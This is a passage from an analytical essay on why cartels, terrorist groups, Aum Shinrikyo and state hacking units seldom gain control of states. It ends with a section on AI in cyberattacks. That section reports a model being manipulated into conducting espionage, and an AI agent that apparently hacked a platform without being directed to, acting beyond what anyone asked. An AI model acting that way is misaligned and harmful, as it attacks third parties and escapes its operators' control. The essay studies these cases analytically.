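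Haiti suggests that criminals' aims depend partly on their opportunities. Where the state was very weak, gangs that others had first used for political ends began to seek power for themselves. Other countries sent money and troops, which shows that criminals trying to take over a failing state can face more than that state's own defences.

### Capture from within

A group can also gain power by bribing officials or installing its own, which is called state capture. This requires no armed attack, and successful capture may never be discovered, so the known cases probably understate how common it is.

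Mexico's best-documented example is Genaro García Luna, the federal security minister from 2006 to 2012, who ran much of the government's fight against the cartels. He was convicted by an American jury in 2023 of colluding with the Sinaloa Cartel and received a sentence of just over 38 years, according to Mexico News Daily's *US charges Sinaloa governor, 9 state officials with drug trafficking*.

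In the newer case, American prosecutors charged Rubén Rocha Moya, the governor of Sinaloa, and nine other current and former officials with drug trafficking and weapons offences in April 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the Chapitos, a faction led by sons of the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, helped Rocha Moya win election by kidnapping and intimidating his rivals, and he promised the faction protection in return. Prosecutors say that the state's deputy attorney general received about $11,000 a month for shielding members from arrest and warning them of planned operations. A police commander in Culiacán, the state capital, allegedly gave the faction unrestricted use of the city's police for a little over $1,600 a month. Rocha Moya denies the allegations.

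Terry Cole, the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, went further in July, saying that the cartels and the Mexican government "are the same thing" (El Imparcial, 2026). Events in August are hard to reconcile with that claim. Rocha Moya ended nearly four months of leave and announced that he was governor again. President Claudia Sheinbaum and other leaders of his party objected, and about a day later he asked to step aside indefinitely, according to ABC News' *Mexican governor indicted by the US seeks leave again* (2026). Even if every charge is true, the governor the Chapitos had bought could not keep his job against the president's wishes.

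They allegedly paid for protection, information, safe passage for drugs and the occasional use of policemen as kidnappers. This was violent corruption at the level of a whole state government, and it served their business.

Some would draw the line between influence and rule less firmly. In *Criminal Governance, Politics of Control in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Robert Muggah argues that organised crime is reshaping democracy in the region through coercion, suppression and substitution. If a faction can decide who stands for governor, voters in that state have lost an important part of their say over who governs them, whatever the faction's motives. But the faction is still some way from national power, let alone decisive power.

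### Mexico in late 2026

Recent events in Mexico give a rough idea of what its cartels could do if they turned on the government. In February 2026 the army killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, or "El Mencho", the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. ABC News' *Mexico's most powerful cartels adapt* (2026) reports that the violent response reached 20 of the country's 32 states and left more than 70 people dead, but lasted only a few days. The cartel used its reach to punish the government for the killing, then resumed its business under new leadership.

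The Sinaloa Cartel has mostly been fighting itself. After the United States detained Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, one of the cartel's founders, in July 2024, his faction and the Chapitos went to war. More than 2,000 people have died, according to La Nación's *Mueren ocho presuntos integrantes de cartel 'Los Chapitos' en choque con autoridades*. The government has stationed about 23 per cent of its troops in the state and arrested hundreds of people, but both factions have replaced their losses by recruiting younger members. In November 2026 Mexican forces captured another Sinaloa leader, Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, and the violence that followed killed 11 people, according to Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11*. The Jalisco cartel and one of the Sinaloa factions are also fighting over the state of Zacatecas, where a car bomb exploded, according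 to Horrell (2026, *Violence in Zacatecas, Mexico Surges as CJNG and Mayiza Clash*).

The Mexican state has failed to suppress the cartels. But when its forces killed the head of the Jalisco cartel and captured a leader of the Sinaloa Cartel, neither group came close to threatening the presidency.

### Unwilling or unable

Escobar's career is evidence against the idea that cartels simply don't want to rule. He won a seat in 1982 as an alternate member of Colombia's lower house, and seems to have enjoyed politics until his opponents exposed the source of his money. He wanted office, and turned to large-scale terror only after the legal route to it had closed.

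A cartel's restraint is weak evidence about its chances of taking over the state, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that ruling the country would be worth V to the cartel's leaders, that their present business is worth B, and that they would lose everything if an attempt failed. An attempt with probability p of success is then worthwhile only if p × V > B, or p > B/V. If the business already provides 60 per cent of what ruling would, the leaders should stay out unless their chance of success is more than 60 per cent.

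The low-bar hypothesis in the earlier Bayesian example gave any capable group a 20 per cent chance of success. A prosperous cartel would leave the government alone whether it believed its chance was 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, so its restraint is almost no evidence of whether the bar is low or high. Bribery weakens this evidence further, because the more of the state a cartel can buy, the less it stands to gain by seizing the rest. By making bribery easier, weak institutions may therefore reduce the number of attempts to seize power.

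How cartels fare when the state attacks them is better evidence that they are unable to seize power. Mexico's largest groups could not keep their own leaders from being imprisoned or killed, and I doubt they could have held the capital against the same army, let alone against the United States. I think this evidence is strongest for groups of their present size and unity. It is much weaker for a group several times larger whose factions did not fight each other, which Mexico has never had.

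## Terrorist groups: whether damage brings political gains

Many terrorist groups, unlike most cartels, openly want to replace a government, and al-Qaeda wants to replace several, so it is harder to explain their failures by saying they never tried. They also cause damage that makes institutions look weak. Most researchers who have studied how often this damage gets the groups what they want find that it seldom does, but they disagree about what should count as success.

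### How often groups get what they want

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms compared stated aims with outcomes for the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups had 42 aims between them and had been active, on average, since 1978. To avoid overstating failure, Abrahms counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism with all of them, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have helped.

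Even so, the groups achieved only three of their 42 aims, or 7 per cent. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka, which they held until the army destroyed them in 2009. Counting four "limited" successes raises the rate to 17 per cent. By comparison, a study cited by Abrahms found that economic sanctions work 34 per cent of the time, and few people consider sanctions a powerful weapon.

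Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers both attacked mainly military and diplomatic targets. Groups of that kind achieved three of their 14 aims, while groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28 aims. Gwern Branwen's essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes the second result as a 0 per cent success rate. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers were the only successful groups. Nine of the 28 groups in the sample preferred military targets, so even if targets made no difference, there would be about a one in ten chance that both successful groups were among those nine. The sample also probably understates success, because the State Department had no reason to list groups that had won and disbanded before 2001.

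*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) avoids that problem by covering all 648 groups in a RAND database that were active between 1968 and 2006. At the end of that period, 244 were still active, and 136 had splintered, with their members carrying on in other groups. The remaining 268 stopped committing terrorism. Police and intelligence agencies broke up 107 of them, military force ended 20, 114 moved into politics, and 27 achieved their goals.

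Later writers quote RAND's success rate as either 10 per cent or 4 per cent, but both figures are based on the same 27 victories.

| Groups in the total | Number | Share that won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All groups | 648 | 4.2% |
| All groups that ended, including those that splintered | 404 | 6.7% |
| Groups that ended and whose members mostly gave up terrorism | 268 | 10.1% |

The lowest figure counts groups that are still fighting as failures, although some may yet win. The highest leaves out groups that splintered, even though they had not won. The middle figure is probably the fairest, but all three may overstate how often terrorism works. According to Jones and Libicki, terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the victories. For example, several groups that wanted an independent Armenia disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, which they had not caused. The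 African National Congress in South Africa is one of the main exceptions.

The winners usually had narrow goals, such as a change of policy or control of some territory. No group that wanted a social revolution, or an empire covering several countries, achieved it. The biggest groups won more than a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won. Nearly two-thirds of all groups had fewer than 100 members. Such a trend would favour the scale explanation over the high-bar one, but people may join a group because it is already winning, and a group that survives for decades has more time to recruit. The largest groups also mostly faced weaker states. Only two of the 30 groups with more than 10,000 members operated in a high-income country.

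The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin re-examined RAND's groups in 2009 and found that fewer than 5 per cent had prevailed. Because the groups are largely the same, her result checks RAND's coding more than it adds new evidence. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan used different data, covering 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. The violent campaigns include guerrilla wars against soldiers, so 26 per cent is not a success rate for terrorism, but it does suggest that violence is a poor way to win even when a movement is large.

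### The case that terrorism works

The political scientist Robert Pape got much more favourable results for suicide terrorism, finding that six of 11 campaigns between 1980 and 2003 came with significant policy changes by the target state. Abrahms replies that ten of the 11 campaigns were against just three countries, and that Pape accepts very small gains. For instance, Pape counts Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 per cent in the same period.

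Much of this dispute is about how to define success. Terrorism succeeds fairly often if any significant concession counts, but rarely if the group has to get what it asked for. Kydd and Walter (2006) also identify purposes that comparing demands with outcomes can miss, such as provoking a government into overreacting or wrecking a peace process. A group can wreck a peace process more easily than it can win its demands, because the two sides only have to stop trusting each other.

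*Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo, 2024) makes the main recent argument for a higher success rate. It distinguishes terrorists from their supporters, who give them money, shelter and status but often want much less than the terrorists do. In its model, the government, the supporters and the terrorists each prefer a different policy on a single scale. Suppose the government prefers 0, the supporters 4 and the terrorists 10. If the government concedes nothing, the supporters are four points from what they want. If the terrorists won and imposed 10, the supporters would be six points away, so they would not back a terrorist victory. But they might back some attacks, or threaten to, if they expected the government to move to 2 or 3 to cut off the terrorists' support. They may even prefer to back extremists, who will fight for less reward.

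Coe and colleagues test this on Hamas and the Provisional IRA, which most scholars count as failures. They find that the target governments sometimes made concessions that satisfied supporters but not the group, after which support for violence and the number of attacks fell. The effect did not last with Hamas, which carried out its deadliest attack in October 2023. Two cases cannot show how common the pattern is, and the model treats thousands of supporters as a single decision-maker. The model also conflicts with Abrahms's view that terrorists usually want the same things as their communities and differ mainly in believing that violence works. If Coe and colleagues are right, his success rates understate what terrorism achieves, because supporters can gain even when the group does not.

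However, the theory of Coe and colleagues implies that a terrorist group that wants to rule may struggle to keep its funding. Its funders may be people who would be worse off if it won, and they have more reason to stop paying as it gets closer to power. The groups that supporters would fund until they took power are relatively moderate and have a serious chance of winning. Coe and colleagues regard these as popular rebellions, not as terrorism in the usual sense.

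### Why attacks harden governments

Terrorists threaten to keep attacking until the target gives in, so the threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end the attacks. Abrahms argues that attacks on civilians destroy this belief. He draws on correspondent inference theory, developed by the psychologist Edward Jones, which holds that people infer what someone wants from the effects of what they do. People who see their fellow citizens killed therefore conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, even if the attackers demand only a province or a troop withdrawal, and so they see no point in making concessions.

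Abrahms argues in *Terrorism works in theory, but not in practice* that governments seldom make strategic concessions after attacks and usually go on the offensive. One of his cases is the bombing of Russian apartment buildings in September 1999. The Russian government blamed Chechen militants and sent its army back into Chechnya. Branwen adds that attacks strengthen hardliners, which makes compromise less likely.

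Weakness does not fully explain why groups that attack civilians win fewer concessions. Weak groups may choose civilian targets because they cannot fight soldiers, and then fail because they are weak. But *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review, describes a later study in which Abrahms took account of both sides' fighting capacity and the scale of the demands, and attacks on civilians were still associated with fewer concessions. However, a statistical study can hardly capture everything that makes a group desperate.

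A group that wants decisive power has a worse problem, because its target would be right if it concluded that the group's aims were unlimited. A government can release prisoners or give up a province in exchange for peace, but it has little to gain from bargaining with an enemy that wants everything.

### Al-Qaeda's strategy and its results

Al-Qaeda wanted to drive the United States out of the Persian Gulf, end American support for Israel and for Arab rulers it considered apostates, and stop what it called "Crusader wars" against Muslims. Abrahms credits it with limited success on the first aim and none on the others. The United States moved most of its troops out of Saudi Arabia in 2003, but only after sending a far larger force into neighbouring Iraq.

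The attacks of 11 September 2001 did far more damage than they cost to carry out. Osama bin Laden boasted in 2004 that they had cost al-Qaeda $500,000 and the United States more than $500 billion. But the damage gave al-Qaeda no authority over any American institution. The United States invaded Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases, and hunted the group's leaders for two decades.

Perhaps al-Qaeda wanted to provoke an invasion that would exhaust the United States. American forces spent 20 years in Afghanistan and then left it to the Taliban. But the Taliban, who were al-Qaeda's hosts, had already ruled most of the country before 2001, and the attacks led to an invasion that kept them out of power for two decades. The United States also killed bin Laden and his successor.

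Jones and Libicki found that al-Qaeda carried out more attacks in the years after 2001 than in its entire previous history, and over a wider area. They nevertheless put its chance of overthrowing any government close to zero, because it had to topple several regimes at once, virtually every government regarded it as an enemy, and none of the 45 defunct religious groups in their data had achieved its aims. That last point is weaker now that the Taliban have retaken Afghanistan, in 2021, and a group that had broken with al-Qaeda has led the capture of Damascus, in 2024. But both won as insurgent armies, and neither took orders from al-Qaeda.

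### Whether members want political results

Al-Qaeda did great damage for little money, yet there were few attacks on that scale. Branwen explains this by arguing that terrorism is mostly a form of socialising. *What Terrorists Really Want* (Abrahms 2008) makes the academic version of this argument, that people use terrorism primarily to develop close ties with fellow terrorists.

He disputes the strategic model, in which terrorists are rational people pursuing political ends, and lists seven habits that do not fit it. For example, groups keep changing their demands, reject compromises that would give them much of what they asked for, and often fight rivals with the same programme more than they fight the common enemy. They also resist disbanding after governments have dealt with their grievances. This behaviour makes more sense if members mainly value the group, which a settlement would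 break up, than if they mainly want a political result.

*Terrorism Is Not About Terror* collects much supporting evidence. Many recruits follow friends or relatives into a group. Former Colombian guerrillas who stayed until their movements disbanded did so partly because membership met social needs and made them feel important, though some also had nowhere else to go. One of al-Qaeda's own strategists complained that its constant changes of target were "random chaos".

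But people can join an organisation for reasons that differ from its goals. Soldiers often fight for their comrades while their armies pursue war aims. RAND's data fit the belonging thesis only in part. Entering politics was the most common ending, at 43 per cent of the 268 groups, though Abrahms writes that terrorist groups seldom take the chance to become nonviolent parties. His "seldom" is defensible, because the share was 18 per cent of all 648 groups. The stronger evidence against his thesis is that groups with narrow goals were more likely to end by entering politics than groups with sweeping ones. Bargaining theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if the goals are only a pretext for companionship.

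The findings on Hamas and the IRA also support the rational-actor view, since violence fell after supporters got concessions. In that model, individual terrorists can be rational even when their cause is nearly hopeless, because supporters reward them with money and status. This explanation resembles the belonging thesis, and both may describe the same recruits.

Abrahms later put more weight on organisation. *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) presents his argument that members far from the leadership are more inclined to attack civilians. If so, leaders may have a sensible political plan that their subordinates ruin. That would be a failure of coordination, which supports the scale explanation rather than the aims explanation.

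The belonging thesis is most convincing about why people join and stay. If it fully explained these groups, most of those in RAND's database would not count as having tried to gain power, though groups whose leaders clearly meant what they said still would.

### Groups with unlimited aims

Abrahms lists 25 cases in which a group aimed to destroy a state or transform its political system. Of these, 22 were failures and three were limited successes. He counts limited successes as neither success nor failure, so he reports that groups failed in all 22 cases. Seven of the 22 failures were attempts to destroy Israel, so they are hardly independent trials. But none of the 25 aims came close to full success, whereas three of the eight aims concerning territory succeeded.

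Very few terrorist groups have had global ambitions. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) study those that might want to destroy humanity or civilisation, and find three sets of beliefs that could lead to that aim. Some people think a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Some think humans must disappear so that the rest of nature can survive. The third is a philosophical argument for ending human life to end suffering, which no known group has explicitly adopted.

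Kallenborn and Ackerman, like Bostrom, expect a few individuals to want the world to end, but they take some comfort from how hard it is for one person to do much about it. A group can do more, but its members have to share the aim, and few ideologies can persuade several people to destroy everyone. The radical environmental group RISE had such an ideology, and hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries.

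### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group with both unlimited aims and substantial means. Shōkō Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded it in Japan in the late 1980s. He taught that he alone had reached the highest level of consciousness. He also predicted a war that would kill nine out of ten people in Japan's large cities, and said that those under Aum's protection would survive and create a new world.

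Asahara first tried to win power legally, but he and other members who stood for parliament in 1990 lost. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that the cult then turned to violence, but in 1989 members had already murdered a lawyer who represented worried parents, along with his wife and son. Asahara came to believe that Aum had to start the war itself, and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. He had expected the war in 1997, but documents police later seized suggest he brought the date forward to 1995.

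Few terrorist groups have had as much expertise, money and political access as Aum Shinrikyo. The members who attacked the Tokyo subway included a former heart surgeon, an electronics engineer and two men who had studied physics at leading universities. In Russia, which its leader Asahara toured in 1992, the cult attracted between 30,000 and 40,000 followers in about three years. Jones and Libicki cite reports that it paid $12 million to well-placed Russian officials and invested some $50 million in the country overall. It gained access to the vice-president and the head of parliament, but this did not give it political power, and Russia later banned the cult.

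Japan's defences against such a group were poor. The law exempted religious organisations from tax and gave them unusually strong protection from official interference. Police could not legally use preventive surveillance, and the main domestic intelligence agency had spent the Cold War watching communists. In June 1994 the cult killed seven people in an attack in the city of Matsumoto, and it was still free to plan another.

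The subway attack on 20 March 1995 killed 12 people by Jones and Libicki's count, or 13 by Kallenborn and Ackerman's, and injured thousands. Two days later police raided 25 of the cult's sites. By mid-May they had arrested more than 200 members, including Asahara, many of them on charges unrelated to the attack. Courts stripped Aum of its religious status, froze its assets and, about a year after the attack, declared it bankrupt. Parliament tightened the law on religious organisations. In one town, farmers dug a moat around an Aum building and kept watch from guard towers for six months. Most of the leaders went to prison, and Japan executed Asahara in 2018. The remaining members renamed the group Aleph and gave up violence.

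Asahara's war never began, and most of his followers left. Japanese institutions had been bad at preventing the attack, as one would expect from the low-bar claim, but they responded to it very effectively. Aum had depended on officials leaving it alone, which they stopped doing once the danger was obvious. A deadlier attack would probably have brought an even harsher response. An attacker that stayed hidden until it was sure of winning might avoid such a response, but Aum could not stay hidden because it needed a spectacular act to draw other countries into a war.

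Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has "vastly outweighed their capability". Directly destroying humanity would take extraordinary skill and resources. A group with modest means might instead sabotage efforts to prevent another catastrophe, or distract governments from dealing with it, but this would destroy humanity only if that other danger was already severe. They judge the overall likelihood extremely low in the near to medium term. In the longer term, they expect it to depend heavily on how widely the necessary technology and know-how spread.

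## State hacking units: why intrusion rarely brings control

Aum Shinrikyo had to hide from its own government, whereas state hackers draw salaries, can spend years on one target, and are backed by an army. If weak defences were enough to let an outsider take control of a country, these hackers would be well placed to do it.

### What states ask their hackers to do

State hacking units mostly spy. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations through one software company and exploited more than a hundred of them (Jason Healey, *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, 2022). Some units steal money. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Others carry out sabotage. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet, a computer virus, to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges.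 Hackers also prepare for war. An American plan called Nitro Zeus would have shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid, but the United States never used it.

None of these tasks involves governing the victim, so the aims explanation covers most state hacking. Ukraine is the important exception, because Russia wanted to keep the whole country within its sphere of influence and had one of the world's most skilled hacking groups working toward that goal for years.

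### Fear of retaliation

A state has cities, banks and trade that an enemy can hit back at. Suppose that an operation is worth G to the government that orders it, that the victim will identify the culprit with probability a, and that retaliation would cost C. The operation is worthwhile only if

G > a × C

If a state has a 50 per cent chance of being identified and retaliation would cost it $10 billion, the operation has to be worth more than $5 billion. Spying is usually worth the risk because governments expect it and seldom punish it heavily. An attack that crippled a rival's economy might not be, especially if the rival had nuclear weapons.

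Retaliation has been fairly mild. The costliest Russian operation, NotPetya in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world. The United States responded with sanctions, and in 2020 it indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Fear of such punishment probably can't explain why hackers have never brought down a government. Still, Healey, who helped create the first military cyber command, thinks state hacking operations have looked limited partly because states "haven't been willing to play for higher stakes". If so, we have mostly seen what attackers do when they are holding back.

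States like hacking partly because it can be done in secret, but secrecy is much more useful to a spy or a saboteur than to a ruler. People can't obey someone they have never heard of, so an attacker who wants to run a country has to come into the open or work through somebody who already gives orders there.

### The subversive trilemma

The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers an explanation that would apply even to a state with no fear of retaliation. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly exploiting flaws in a system of rules to turn the system against its owners. Hackers do this to computers, much as a spy might do it to an organisation by getting a job at its factory and wrecking the machinery.

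Subversion needs few resources because the victim's own equipment does the damage, and secrecy makes it less risky than war, but it is hard to carry out. Attackers have to find a weakness in a system that somebody else designed, exploit it and stay inside without being noticed, and then get the system to do what they want. If the victim discovers them too early, the operation normally fails, because the victim can arrest the spy, or delete the malicious software and repair the flaw. Discovery is less of a problem for an army, since a tank can still fire after the enemy has seen it.

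Maschmeyer argues that these requirements limit three things. One is speed, the time from the start of an operation until it takes effect. Operations are slow because attackers have to study the target first, often for months. Spies can sometimes save time by blackmailing someone or breaking down a door, but hackers can't use force on software.

The intensity of an attack depends on how badly it harms each target and how many targets it hits. An attacker can cause a blackout by hacking only if computers control the power supply, and the systems that matter most tend to have the best protection. Reaching more systems also makes it more likely that a victim will notice.

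Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of using it. Maschmeyer judges it by whether the victim discovered the operation early, whether the intended effect happened, how quickly the victim undid it, and how much harm spread to others. Attackers control only the parts of a system that they have learned to use, and even those may respond unexpectedly. In 1988 the Morris Worm, a program designed to map networks harmlessly, disrupted much of the early internet.

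The trilemma is that attackers who gain speed, effect or control usually lose some of the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and can't reach the best-protected systems. Attackers who want a bigger effect need wider access, which takes longer to get and is harder to hide. Greater control requires more preparation, and often a deliberate limit on how far the attack spreads.

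A fast, intense operation is therefore likely to go wrong, while a fast, well-controlled one will probably be too small to matter. An intense, well-controlled operation can take so long that the crisis ends, or the victim finds the intruders, before it has any effect. Stuxnet took about five years to develop, yet it still spread far beyond the Iranian plant, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

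Maschmeyer allows for rare "unicorn" cases in which hackers are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. He also states that the trade-off holds with all else equal, so a better group can beat a worse one on speed, intensity and control at once but still face a trade-off among the three.

### Five Russian operations against Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine before the full invasion of 2022. He interviewed 23 people in Ukraine and used leaked emails and technical investigations of the attacks. The conditions favoured the attacker because Russia was much stronger, its spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian factories ran on Russian technology. He reasoned that if hackers could not get strategic results there, they would struggle to get them elsewhere.

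| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Strategic result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Negligible: the vote went ahead |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Negligible |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of the city without power for 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, with damage in 65 countries | Ukraine's GDP about 0.5% lower, but no change in its foreign policy |
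| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets, most of them in Russia | Negligible |

The hackers rushed the election attack because Ukraine had called the vote unexpectedly. They overlooked the commission's backups, which its staff used to restore the system before polling day.

Sandworm, a group that analysts link to the GRU, carried out the other four. All the power companies hit by its 2015 blackout had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none acted on it. After the lights went out, staff at the Soviet-era facilities switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The outage affected less than 1 per cent of the population. A year later Sandworm had software that could, in theory, physically damage equipment, but a basic error made that part fail. The electricity company had also learned from the earlier attack and recovered much faster.

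NotPetya came closest to a strategic success. Sandworm spread it through a popular accounting program whose maker had left a server without updates for about four years. The malware destroyed data on every computer it infected and spread much further than its creators seem to have expected. Its victims included Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Maschmeyer distinguishes an attack's strategic impact from its strategic value. NotPetya had a large impact, but sanctions offset part of its value to Russia, and Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union.

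For BadRabbit, Sandworm reused much of the same code but made the damage reversible and the spread easier to contain. The attack worked as intended but made little difference.

These cases fit the trilemma, but the test is weaker than it looks in the table. It covers only five operations, all against one country and four by the same group. The 31 months for the Kyiv attack are counted from the same start date as the 19 months for its predecessor, so the second attack took about one extra year. Sandworm seems to have begun BadRabbit before NotPetya, which makes elapsed time a poor measure of the work involved. Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five operations tested the prediction that extra speed alone reduces both intensity and control.

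The evidence on control of the country is clearer. In 2014 Russia took Crimea and, through its proxies, part of the Donbas, using soldiers without insignia, local allies and a referendum organised from Moscow. Maschmeyer found no sign that hacking contributed to these gains.

### The war since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many experts expected hackers to play a large part. Ciaran Martin (2024), who founded and led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls a prediction from Chatham House, a British research institute, that Vladimir Putin could conquer territory by cyberattack alone. His article, *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power*, reviews a book by Maschmeyer that covers the first part of the war.

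Russia's hackers fell well short of their aims in sabotage, economic disruption and support for troops. The groups behind the earlier blackouts tried to repeat them in much less time and failed, as the trilemma would predict. Better Ukrainian defences, built with Western help, also contributed. Hacking was most useful for gathering intelligence.

The main dispute is about how much Russia gained by disabling Viasat, a satellite network the Ukrainian military used, as the invasion began. Senior Ukrainian officials assured Maschmeyer that commanders had other ways to communicate. Other experts strongly disagree and think the attack had a significant effect. Even if they are right, the attack helped an army that still had to take ground by force.

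Some proponents of cyber power reply that the best operations remain secret. That is plausible for spying and perhaps for subtle sabotage, but less so for the takeover of a government, which would be hard to hide for long. They also argue that another country might combine hacking with an invasion more skilfully than Russia did, and one badly managed war doesn't rule that out.

Russia had tried for eight years to pull Ukraine back without a full-scale war, but Ukrainians' trust in their government rose over that period. When Putin decided to take the country, he launched a full-scale invasion. Russia had the motive and the hackers, so the explanation based on aims does not account for this case.

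### Healey's criticism and Maschmeyer's reply

Healey finds Maschmeyer's trilemma persuasive but disagrees with its scope. The trade-off may not be specific to subversion, since bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control. He would also add secrecy as a fourth quantity that attackers can trade away. For instance, the Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers cared little about staying hidden and gained speed and reach as a result.

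He also objects to judging each operation separately, because many small attacks might add up to something large. A single attack on a widely used product can also reach thousands of victims, as SolarWinds and NotPetya did, so the usual picture of one attacker against one target leaves out the most consequential cases.

Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the destructive power of bombs doesn't depend on the enemy's ignorance, so armies escape the trilemma that constrains hackers. He treats secrecy as a requirement for every operation until it takes effect. The Exchange campaign was spying, which his theory doesn't cover, and Microsoft soon discovered it and issued a patch. He agrees that attacks on thousands of victims at once can be enormous, but argues that the attacker is then less able to predict the result.

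Healey and Maschmeyer disagree most about what would happen if a state stopped holding back. Healey thinks that a regime fighting for survival might take risks that no state has taken so far, including an attack on the internet as a whole. Maschmeyer asks what such a state would gain, since it would also hurt itself. He thinks unrestrained attackers would still face the trilemma, and that aiming for greater effects makes it worse.

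Both can be right because they have different outcomes in mind. A desperate state that stopped caring where the damage fell could do far more of it than Sandworm did, but it would not gain a working country to rule. For anyone who wants decisive power, control is the hardest of the three to give up. Healey's point about accumulation is harder to answer from five cases, since a long campaign might weaken a state in ways that no single attack reveals. In Ukraine, at least, eight years of such a campaign did not have that effect.

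### Covert regime change

States tried to overthrow one another's governments in secret long before they had computers. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke studied more than 60 secret American attempts during the Cold War to replace foreign governments or keep unfriendly parties out of power. About four in ten succeeded, and funding friendly parties worked much more often than arming rebels.

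Maschmeyer correctly cites her work as evidence that subversion usually fails, but a 40 per cent success rate is high compared with the other groups in the record. Terrorist groups achieved 7 per cent of their aims in Abrahms's sample, and no hacking unit is known to have brought down a government by intrusion alone. Martin similarly objects that many people would say American operations in Latin America and elsewhere often overcame the trilemma.

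The figure needs some care because the United States was a superpower choosing mostly weaker targets. The attempts were also not independent, since some countries were counted more than once. Success meant that a friendly government took or stayed in office, and such governments had their own interests.

The successful operations depended on people who already had a following or a command. Czechoslovakia in 1968 shows how much such a person can matter. Moscow first tried to remove the reformist leader Alexander Dubček by subversion, and failed. It then had to invade, but the Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks because the pro-Moscow defence minister ordered it not to resist.

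A hacker who has broken into a defence ministry can copy its files or wipe its computers, but doesn't have the minister's authority over the soldiers. Maschmeyer therefore thinks that hacking alone probably can't bring about regime change, and is most useful when combined with traditional subversion. An attacker that could both break into systems and recruit insiders would be more dangerous than Sandworm was on its own.

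### Whether AI loosens the trilemma

Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers map networks and manage large operations, which could give them more control. He also expected it to help defenders detect intruders, so the trilemma would still hold. Healey doubted that the benefits would be equal, because only a few organisations, the "security one percent", could afford AI-driven defences. Since they wrote, in 2021 and 2022, some evidence from real attacks has emerged.

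In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its model Claude into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. Only some of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), and Anthropic then banned the accounts involved.

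Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an operation a year later in which AI agents did everything from finding weaknesses to breaking in. Investigators recovered data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. An increase is what one would expect if AI were helping attackers, but one month's figure doesn't establish that AI caused it.

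AI clearly speeds up attacks. Before the 2015 blackout, Sandworm spent about five months reaching the control systems and another 14 learning how to operate them. If an AI system that already understood power stations could cut the learning to one month, the preparation would fall from about 19 months to six. Some of the remaining time would be harder to cut, because intruders often have to wait for someone at the target to make a mistake.

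Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that AI also lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, at every stage of an operation. One group in the report targeted more than 20 government, diplomatic and defence organisations. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the group's activity matched that of a unit which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's cases probably understate what AI can now do for hackers, since almost none involved its most capable models.

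There is much less evidence that AI gives attackers better control. Google's analysts found that the automated tools were faster but less stealthy, and left obvious traces. After a software maker repaired two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most were probably written by AI, and most did not work. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Attackers who use AI may therefore lose control in a new way, when their own agent does something nobody asked for.

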